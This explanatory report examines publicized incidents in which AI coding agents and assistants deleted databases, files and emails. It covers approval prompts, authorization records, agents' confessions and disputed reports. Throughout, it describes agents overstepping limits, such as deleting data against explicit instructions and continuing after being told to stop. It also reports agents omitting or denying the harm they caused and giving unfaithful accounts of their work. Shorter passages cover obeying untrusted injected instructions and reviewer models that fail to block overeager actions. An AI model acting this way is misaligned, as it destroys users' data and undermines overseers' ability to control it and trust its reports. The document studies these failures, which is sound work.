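The two descriptions are compatible, since they can apply to different steps. If an agent creates a temporary folder for a test, most users would want it to delete the folder afterwards. Deleting the wrong folder at that point is a slip, and nothing published about Shumer's case suggests that the agent meant to destroy his documents. When Shumer asked what had happened, the agent described "a serious local data-loss incident". Sottiaux could have strengthened his case by publishing the model's reasoning from one of these sessions, because "honest" is a claim about what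 the model was trying to do.

"Honest mistake" describes Kudish's loss less well. The wrong path was presumably a slip too, but it did harm only because Sol had started a cleanup that nobody wanted. The phrase doesn't fit the case of the virtual machines at all, because Sol replaced the user's choice with its own.

Lemos's loss was mostly due to his settings. It was reasonable for Sol to run tests after generating test data, and the address it used was labeled as a test database. But Lemos had asked for data for local testing, and the address led to Neon's servers. Sol therefore had good reason to check before running tests that delete records, although the address wasn't necessarily wrong, since developers do keep test databases on such services.

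OpenAI knew before the release that Sol was more likely to overstep than GPT-5.5, so 鹭羽 is partly right to argue that it knew about the problem and went ahead anyway. But there is no sign that OpenAI knew about the `$HOME` error, and its published tests were unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI also warned in the card that users should supervise the agent's work, particularly in long sessions.

That advice was hard to follow in ultra mode, where several subagents can work at once, and few users read a system card before trying a new model. OpenAI was in a better position than its users to act on what it had measured. It could have kept the cautionary prompts until it knew how the model behaved outside the company. It could also have made Codex ask before running any command that deletes a whole home folder, even in full access mode, as Claude Code's closest equivalent to that mode does by default.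 Asking first would probably have stopped the command on Shumer's Mac, but it would not have protected Lemos's database.

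## What had the agents been told, and did they ask first?

Shumer and Lemos had both turned off approval prompts before GPT-5.6 Sol deleted their data, and no published account mentions a rule against the deletions. Lemkin had told Replit's agent in writing not to change anything, but it deleted his database anyway. The table compares what each user had told the agent with what the agent asked before the step that caused the loss. "Not known" means that the accounts cited in earlier sections do not include this information. The table omits Amazon's Kiro because the facts are in dispute, as explained in the section on the reliability of reports.

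| Case | Instruction in force | Approval prompts | Question from the agent | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, 2024 | Log in to another computer | Apparently off | None reported | None, but he later let it continue |
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes without explicit permission | Not known | None | None |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Rename a folder and move its files | Not known | It proposed a new folder | Not known |
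| Antigravity, November 2025 | Clear a server's cache | Off | None reported | None for the whole drive |
| Claude Code, home directory, December 2025 | Clean up packages in an old project | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Claude Cowork, February 2026 | Organize a desktop | Not known | Only about temporary Office files | For the Office files, not the photos |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete only the new duplicates | Off | None, but it announced `terraform destroy` | Grigorev let it go ahead |
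| PocketOS, April 2026 | No destructive git commands | Not known | None | None |
| Shumer, July 2026 | A cleanup, possibly the agent's idea | Off | None reported | None reported |
| Kudish, July 2026 | A task that included no cleanup | Not known | None reported | Not known |
| Lemos, July 2026 | Make sample data for local tests | Off | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's virtual machines, 2026 | Delete machines 1, 2 and 3 | Not known | None | Only for machines 1, 2 and 3 |
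| Comparison site, July 2026 | Rework pages and fix the database | Not known | None reported | Broad permission in advance |
| Claude Code, junctions, September 2026 | Make a set of repairs | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| OpenClaw (an assistant), February 2026 | Suggest deletions, then wait | Not known | None | None |

Approval prompts were off in four cases and apparently in a fifth. No account clearly shows that they were on in any other case, although Cowork's request about the Office files may have been an approval prompt.

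As far as the accounts show, no agent asked about the step that did the damage. This is partly because nobody writes a post about an agent that asks, is told "no", and deletes nothing, so the table can't show how often agents ask.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 500,000 Claude Code turns from ordinary use. When Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Several incidents in the table involved simple tasks, such as clearing a cache, so asking more often about complex work might not have helped.

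The many gaps in the table also have a technical cause. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents keep no separate record of what the user authorized. The permission is in the conversation, in ordinary language, and someone has to find and interpret it afterwards. Even Grigorev has described his own consent to `terraform destroy` in two different ways.

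### Wrong targets and broken instructions

Wang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the 67 coding-agent incidents in their study. Some of the incidents are not deletions. In one, agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories.

| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Obeyed text from an outside source, such as a web page | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, account or similar | 21 |
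| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 6 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step without the check a human process would require | 6 |
| Untrusted component | Used a malicious or secretly changed tool or package | 4 |
| Failure escalation | Turned an error into something worse while recovering from it | 2 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task | 1 |

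The two "untrusted" causes mostly involve an attacker. In 21 of the 36 incidents with other causes, the agent acted on the wrong target, and in only six did it break an instruction. This suggests stricter rules would prevent a minority of these losses. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy can delete it while believing it is obeying a rule to leave production alone.

Users had probably given a relevant instruction in more than six cases, because when several causes applied, the researchers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. For example, they count DataTalks.Club as a wrong target, although Grigorev later said he had told the agent not to touch production. Goal overreach may have occurred in more than the one case counted for the same reason, since an agent can delete the wrong thing in a step that nobody requested.

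Two language models labeled the incidents from summaries, and a third settled their disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label. When a model relabeled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause in 55. The labels are reliable enough to trust the gap between 21 and six, but not the order of the smaller categories.

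### When the user had forbidden the step

The Replit agent quoted Lemkin's directives in its replies after the deletion, so it could still read them at that point. This doesn't prove that the directives were in the model's context when it ran the command, but nothing suggests that they were missing.

Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to Cursor's agent, which acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. According to Crane, the agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running, and a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. If the account is right, the model disobeyed an instruction it had just acknowledged, and the software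 that should have blocked the commands also failed. But Crane was describing the incident secondhand, in a post that made a case against Cursor.

### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

Summer Yue, whose emails OpenClaw deleted without permission, could explain why the personal assistant had stopped waiting for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

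In February 2026 Yue gave the agent her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted by Willison). The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction of the conversation, and Yue wrote that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent then trashed and archived emails in bulk without showing her a plan. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that it deleted more than 200.

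Yue's screenshots show her trying to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it to describe what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She had to shut it down on the Mac mini it was running on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*.

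The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting without approval. It doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages when the deletions were already under way. It is unclear whether the model received them before it produced its next commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings files, but wondered whether she had missed one. The lost-instruction explanation is still more convincing than most in this field, because it comes from the user and not the agent, and because compaction is known to drop text.

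The weeks of testing could not have exposed the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. In a long session, compaction could also drop a code freeze that a programmer declared in a chat message. A rule in a standing file is safer if the program reloads the file into the prompt after compaction.

### Steps that no rule covered

In most of the other cases, the user had set an ordinary task and said nothing about the step that caused the loss. Shlegeris had asked his agent to connect to a computer, and few people would think to forbid replacing the operating system's kernel when making that request. No technical check stopped the agent either. The login used stored keys instead of a password, and the account had administrator rights, according to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*.

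PocketOS had written safety rules for its project, and Crane stresses that the agent was working under them. The agent's confession opens by quoting an all-caps rule against ever guessing, apparently one of PocketOS's. In principle, that rule covers almost any mistake, but it only helps if the model detects that it is guessing.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of similar incidents among its own staff. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whether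 it belonged to someone else.

Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. By its own account, the PocketOS agent did both, since it decided on a deletion nobody had requested and assumed it would affect only staging.

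The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode also makes mistakes when requests are vague. In tests on 52 real overeager actions, it allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server.

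### Why do people switch approval prompts off?

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team at an unnamed company where three developers had turned off their coding agents' confirmation prompts. Routine prompts had interrupted their work, and the agents were faster without them. The developers' computers also held credentials for the production databases. The title refers to the public identifiers for flaws in software products, and nothing in this team's software was broken.

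While helping with debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on production systems. The developer had created both tables shortly before as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost no data and did not treat the commands as incidents. But the setup would have allowed the same command on an important table. Salomon and colleagues, of the security company Bluebear Security, reconstructed the events from settings, session records and database logs that they can't release. They don't claim that the case shows how common such setups are.

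The developers' experience helps explain why people keep the prompts off. They benefited from faster agents every day, and even the two commands that looked alarming turned out to be harmless, so nothing that happened gave them a reason to turn the prompts back on.

OpenAI reports the same frustration among Codex users. Many of the actions that need approval in the default mode are harmless network calls or small scripts, and a long job can't run in the background if it stops for approval every few minutes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Manual approval would have interrupted users for 720 of them, while an automatic reviewer rejected seven. If the reviewer was right, a person would have answered about a hundred prompts for each action that should have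 been blocked.

Some users switch to full access mode, while others keep the prompts but write exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that begins with `python`, and a Python script can delete files as easily as `rm`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or prompts.

People also turn approval prompts off more as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's February study. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

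Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising, but in a different way. Interrupting works when a mistake unfolds slowly. Grigorev stopped Terraform after it had created a few duplicates, because he noticed the list was too long. A single request deleted PocketOS's database, so nobody could have interrupted the deletion partway through.

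### Would a prompt have helped?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Careful users could also approve prompts at a high rate, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

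Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The share of testers who didn't approve the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have clicked "approve" so often. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because more than 80% did so even early on. They may not have understood the command, or may not have expected to need to guard against anything.

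The testers were also working on a study's code, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. People protecting their own data would probably do better, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode, so it had an interest in a low number. Willison, who has no such interest, agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely.

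The cases in the table suggest that approval prompts help only in some situations. The Antigravity user might have noticed the drive letter in a prompt, but the commands that deleted the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club databases didn't show that live data was at risk.

Salomon and colleagues call badly placed approvals "click-through theater" and want approval required only for actions with serious consequences. People would then have fewer prompts to read, but someone would still have to decide in advance which actions are serious. In the paper's example, the same command was harmless on a scratch table but could have been disastrous on another table.

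### Does an agent have to see the danger before it asks?

The agents may not have asked because they saw no risk. Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this in their rebuilt incidents. They had a model read the transcripts of 164 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm. The agent's own text never named the hazard before the harmful step. In 64 sessions, the output of an earlier command, such as a list of zero-byte files, had shown the hazard. In 15 of those 64, the agent quoted that evidence but did not treat it as a risk.

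In the other 100 sessions, no output had shown the agent the hazard before it acted. These figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts, which may not show everything the agents detected. Still, they are consistent with the publicized cases, in which agents mostly described their plans as routine.

An agent can have a reason to ask for permission even when it doesn't see a danger. In the rebuild of the Replit incident, Codex and Claude Code both asked because of the code freeze, which gave them a reason to ask whether or not they had realized that the tests would wipe the live database.

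Several of the agents in the table had other reasons to stop. The PocketOS agent was about to delete storage during a task that didn't call for any deletion. Sol had permission to delete three machines but couldn't find them. Both agents could have seen that their next step differed from what the user had asked for, even without knowing that live data or unsaved work was at risk. So could the agent that ran a cleanup Kudish never requested.

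The argument is stronger when an agent acts on the wrong target during an authorized task. The Antigravity user had asked for a deletion, and an agent that believed its command pointed to the cache would have had no reason to ask first. The user would have said yes to "Shall I clear the cache?", so checking the path would have helped more than asking.

In 42 of 208 harmful sessions across five models, the model tended to repeat the harmful step even when the researchers stated the hazard immediately before it. Most of these sessions came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

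An agent could be told to ask before every irreversible command, whatever it believes about the target. That rule would have applied to most of the losses in the table. But it would also have interrupted the developers over two scratch tables and other programmers over old build folders, and people who get too many questions stop reading them. A question is worth the interruption when the agent can't find the answer with a harmless command. Sol could have kept searching for the three missing machines, but only the user could say whether three others were acceptable.

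## Can an agent's own account of a deletion be believed?

Users usually question an agent after it deletes something without asking. The agents' answers made headlines because they read like human confessions. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, Gemini CLI that it had been incompetent, and the agent at PocketOS that it had violated its principles. These answers include checkable facts, but usually nobody can verify the agent's explanation for what it did.

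### How a confession comes about

An agent answers a question about a deletion the way it answers any other message. The program adds the user's question and accusation to the session's history, and the model writes a reply that fits the text so far. The history normally includes the earlier commands and their output, unless compaction has removed them. It does not include the calculations inside the model that favored one command over another, so the model can give a plausible reason for the deletion without any access to what led it to choose that command.

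The model that explains a deletion may not even be the one that carried it out. Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 before the deletion. If he had switched back right afterward, Opus 4 would have received the same history and could have produced a first-person apology for a command that Sonnet 4 had generated.

The user's tone also affects the agent's account. In *Do not yell at the language model*, a blog post written a few days after the Replit story spread, Goedecke argues that Lemkin shaped the answers he got. Lemkin kept saying the agent was lying and had it write an apology letter, and Goedecke infers that he pressed it on its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. A model's earlier messages strongly influence its next one, so one admission makes another more likely. Goedecke offers no experiment, but the screenshots fit his argument because the agent's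 main admission repeated most of the words in Lemkin's question.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, a 2026 paper on explanations by language models, compares them to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries give false explanations that they sincerely believe. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described healthy people who gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another, although those reasons had not determined their choice. An agent's claim that it "panicked" could similarly be false without being a lie.

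Some models also admit to things too easily. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how three models answered questions about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The study counts these as false confessions, although some may be true, since ordinary models do invent citations. The sample was small, with 40 questions per trait. Still, the gap suggests that a confession depends partly on which model the user questions.

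### What can be checked?

The table sorts statements from the incidents by the evidence that would settle them.

| What the agent wrote | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: it had deleted the production data | Replit's records | True, according to Masad |
| Replit: `db:push` was the cause | The command log and the script behind the command | Unknown |
| Replit: no rollback was possible | An attempted rollback | False |
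| Replit: it had panicked | No known record | Nobody can check it |
| PocketOS: it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Any reasoning the model wrote before the request | Unknown |
| Antigravity: the system had mishandled the command | The model's text next to the command Windows received | Unknown |
| Comparison site: it had destroyed the database | The tables | True |

Replit's agent correctly reported the deletion but, in the same conversation, was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. A Replit spokesperson credited the successful rollback to the platform's "checkpoints", saved states of a project, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026).

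This difference is not surprising, because an agent's own commands are in its history, while whether data can be recovered depends on a system outside the conversation. Replit's agent had no documentation on rollback and apparently never tried it. An agent that has looked up the backups deserves more trust about recovery than one answering from general knowledge.

An agent can correctly admit to a deletion and still be wrong about its cause. Masad confirmed the deletion but did not confirm that `db:push` caused it, and the agent's account of that command doesn't fully explain the loss.

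### Do agents accurately report what they did?

The best evidence on destructive actions comes from Wang and colleagues, who judged harm by the final state of the test system and ignored the agent's report. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%). GPT-5.6-luna, one of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

These figures count agents that didn't mention the harm together with agents that denied it. An agent can't report harm it hasn't noticed, and in many sessions nothing had shown the agent the hazard before it acted. The figures therefore measure how often a user who relied on the final message would have been misinformed, not how often an agent concealed something it had detected.

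But agents also leave out risks that they have noticed. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects containing a planted file with the same name as a software library, so that the computer could run the planted code instead of the library. The planted code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of these, the agent wrote something at some point that showed it was aware of a risk, but agents mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs.

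Agents' reports on ordinary work have similar problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports from real sessions that developers had chosen to make public. One researcher compared each report with the commands and conversation before it, and a second checked the result. At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 162 reports, or 37%. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on an older version of the program.

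The same researchers also studied agents' claims that they withdrew after a user challenged them. Of the 339 claims the researchers could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4% misreported whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. This is consistent with agents reporting their commands more reliably than the consequences. However, users may notice a broken program more often than a wrong statement about a command, which could also explain the difference.

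Yang and colleagues did not treat an agent's admission as proof of an error. They set aside another 56 claims because they could not establish the state of the work from the records, even though the agents had admitted they were wrong.

A report may also be accurate but omit the command that mattered most. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analyzed 5,851 sessions from the same public collection. The agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only this message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Any summary has to leave out most steps, but these messages covered no larger a share in sessions that later needed human correction. About 0.3% of all actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with its contents, and a user can't assume that the summary will mention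 them.

### Do they know why they did it?

To test a model's explanation of a choice, researchers need to know the real reason for it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the reason themselves. They asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the answers almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's own written reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. They tried an extreme reason, that Einstein is human and the model hates humans, and a mild one, that pseudoscientific groups have misused his name.

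Across 50 questions, the planted reasons cut the share of answers that mentioned the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. The table shows how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Extreme reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
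| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

In most of the other answers, the models gave unrelated but respectable explanations, such as having favored scientists who worked mostly in the 20th century. The planted reason was apparently still in the conversation, since some replies described it in detail. So a model may give a false reason even when the conversation contains the real one.

The results for the mild reasons are more relevant to the incidents. The models rarely repeated the extreme reasons, which may be because developers train them not to write hateful text. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low, because the 30,000 follow-up questions seem to include cases in which the model had named the item anyway. The experiment used list questions and three models with public weights, none of which appears in the publicized deletions.

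*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested newer commercial models (GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8) on decisions with safety risks. Some changes to the scenarios substantially altered the models' decisions, but their explanations didn't mention those changes.

A model's explanations can still contain real information about how it tends to decide. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's decisions more accurately after reading its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. After a deletion, though, the user wants to know what caused one particular choice, and an accurate description of the model's general habits may not apply to it.

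A true explanation could also be a lucky guess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses "introspection" only for self-reports that match the behavior and arise from the same cause. In its experiments, models learned a behavior much earlier in training than they learned to describe it accurately.

On this evidence, the PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed is plausible, since its request showed no sign of a check. But it would be a mistake to treat it as a record of the agent's reasoning at the time.

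### When an admission helps

A quick admission can still save data. Within minutes, and without being accused, Claude Opus 5 told the comparison site's developer that the database was gone, so the developer could stop the work and look for other copies. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash acknowledged the harm in the final message of its remaining 59 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in its remaining 31, so a user who read one of those messages would have known to stop.

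Many kinds of recovery have a deadline, such as the 30 days Davidov had to restore the family photos. If an agent reports a loss that didn't happen, the user wastes a few minutes checking, but if it doesn't report a real one, the user may keep working until the last copy is gone.

The user should act at once on a report that data is missing, but should not accept a statement that it can't be recovered. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back after an agent, a support team or the documentation had suggested they couldn't.

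Asking an agent factual questions is also more useful than demanding an apology. It can use the history to answer "Which commands did you run in the last ten minutes, and what did each one return?", whereas "Why did you do this to me?" encourages it to make up an explanation. Goedecke recommends correcting the model calmly, or going back and editing the message that preceded the mistake. After a deletion, it is safer to save the whole conversation first, because it may contain the only copy of the commands.

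A model can also help to read the evidence. In the case of the deleted home directory, Claude used the log to identify the `~/` that caused the deletion, and anyone with the same log could check its answer.

### Records that can replace the account

The most useful record is a log that the surrounding software writes as each command runs, because the model doesn't compose it. For each command, the log should contain the text the model wrote, the folder it ran in, the time and the output. It should also show the command after the shell has replaced shorthand such as `$HOME`, since the GPT-5.6 deletions may have depended on that step.

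A command log isn't always enough to check an agent's account of a deletion. In the Replit case, an investigator would also need the script behind `db:push` and the database's log. In the PocketOS case, they would also need Railway's records of the volume.

The state of the system can mislead too. The planted code in the tests left a marker file when it ran, but some agents deleted or overwrote that file. In another trial, the agent wrote its own report to the marker's location, although the code had never run. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had an independent history of the file system. Such logs should be kept where the agent has no permission to write, particularly in full access mode.

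To find out whether deleted data can be recovered, someone has to check the list of backups and then restore one, preferably into a separate system. The list may be incomplete, as it was for Grigorev and Crane, so it is worth asking the hosting provider even if the dashboard shows no backups.

The reason for an agent's choice is the hardest part to reconstruct. Reasoning the model wrote before the command is better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards, because Hao and colleagues showed that changing the earlier reasoning changes what the model does. That reasoning may still omit other influences. Wang and colleagues reran the harmful step with one change, such as an added warning, and did not use the agents' explanations. They counted the warning's absence as a cause if the same model caused harm much less often with the warning added and a neutral note of equal length did not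 have the same effect.

Such a test is possible only if someone has kept a record of what the model received. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Replit and PocketOS incidents to explain what evidence a company would need to prove a loss to an insurer. The list includes the prompts, the retrieved context, the model version, the tool calls, the credentials, the approvals and the resulting actions. Without the model version, an investigator might rerun the session on a newer model that behaves differently.

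Software can help compare reports with records. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the session's log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. A language model did much worse in a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who used it to judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader considered unsupported, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

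## How many incidents are there, and how far can the reports be trusted?

Victims, companies and journalists sometimes contradict each other about what an agent did. Amazon disputes a newspaper's claim that its coding agent Kiro caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services, and a Swedish broadcaster denies that AI deleted a television season. Researchers who count incidents have to rely on reports like these.

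### Did Amazon's Kiro cause an outage?

On February 20, 2026, the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025 followed changes made by Kiro. The report was based on four unnamed sources, according to the technology news site GeekWire. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources the system ran on. Developers often do this to a broken test environment because nobody depends on it, but doing it to a live system stops the service until the new environment works.

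A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable", and that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. GeekWire adds that the region was in mainland China. Neither side mentions any lost data. A spokesperson called the event "brief" in an email to Reuters, quoted in The Standard, but the blog post gives no duration and doesn't dispute the 13 hours.

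Amazon also called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The two accounts of the December interruption are mostly compatible. A role with too many permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but that doesn't explain why Kiro chose to. Amazon doesn't deny in its post that Kiro made this choice. It argues that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any developer tool or manual change. That is true of the permissions, but an ordinary tool deletes an environment only when a person or script tells it to. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that a second person did not always check such access before.

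Amazon sells agentic tools, so it has a commercial reason to blame the configuration. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much they saw. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. That report might show what the engineers asked Kiro to do and whether anyone approved the deletion.

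A second dispute, in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's shopping site, gives some reason not to treat a company's statement as conclusive. Fortune reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its assertions. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates this second rebuttal to March 11. Whoever removed the reference may have been correcting an error, but readers of the public statement couldn't know that an earlier draft had listed AI as a factor.

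### Did an AI agent delete a television season?

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. According to the sources, the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, "TV4 postpones premiere"). TV4, the broadcaster, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

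The story reached English-language readers the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* opens by stating as fact that an agent deleted the edit. Further down, it reports that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), published on October 19, gives more prominence to TV4's finding that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved. TV4's program director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the season could be edited again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

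TV4 hasn't proved this in public, since the coverage contains no server log and the finding comes from TV4 itself. TV4's finding is still better evidence than the original claim, because TV4 could question the people who worked on the show. It also doesn't sell AI agents, so it had less reason than Amazon to clear one of blame.

"Human error" also means different things in the two cases. Amazon's explanation is compatible with an agent having carried out the deletion using permissions that a person had set wrongly, while TV4's rules out any agent involvement. Wang and colleagues therefore include the Kiro case among their agent incidents and treat the television report as contradicted.

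### What did an audit of 253 reports find?

Wang and colleagues checked the television story as part of an audit of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents found the reports in six rounds of web searches. Other agents then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's post. A person decided the cases where no agent could confirm a source.

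The sources confirmed 168 of the records as written. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

Only two contradictions in 253 is reassuring, but "confirmed" means only that a record agrees with its best source, which may be the victim. A record of the DataTalks.Club deletion could be confirmed by matching Grigorev's newsletter, even though the story came from Grigorev originally. The audit can catch a newspaper that misreported a post, but not a victim who misremembered the incident, or who invented it and supplied consistent details.

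Wang and colleagues corrected their own records of the incidents, and some of the errors may have come from the agents that wrote those records. The corrections therefore don't show that journalists got facts wrong in 30% of cases.

When several incidents were similar, the researchers preferred the one with the strongest evidence. They ranked a company's own postmortem first, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news reports alone. The Replit deletion ranks fairly high because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. Claude Code's deletion of 48,218 files ranks near the bottom because the only public source was a Reddit post that has disappeared. The scale works less well when the company with the best records also has the most to lose, as in the Kiro case.

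After the audit, 199 incidents met the study's conditions for a rebuild. The main conditions were that a source confirmed the incident and that an action the agent chose caused the harm. Only 29 of the 199 incidents rest on news reports alone.

Seventy-two of the 199 caused harm in real use. Nobody was attacking the agent in 62 of these, and the most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), followed by disclosure of data and escape from containment (ten each). The 32 presumably include losses caused by other kinds of agents, such as OpenClaw's deletion of Yue's emails, so the number for coding agents is lower.

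The figure of 62 is approximate because, for 6 of the 72 incidents, the model that relabeled them disagreed with the first labels about whether there had been an attacker.

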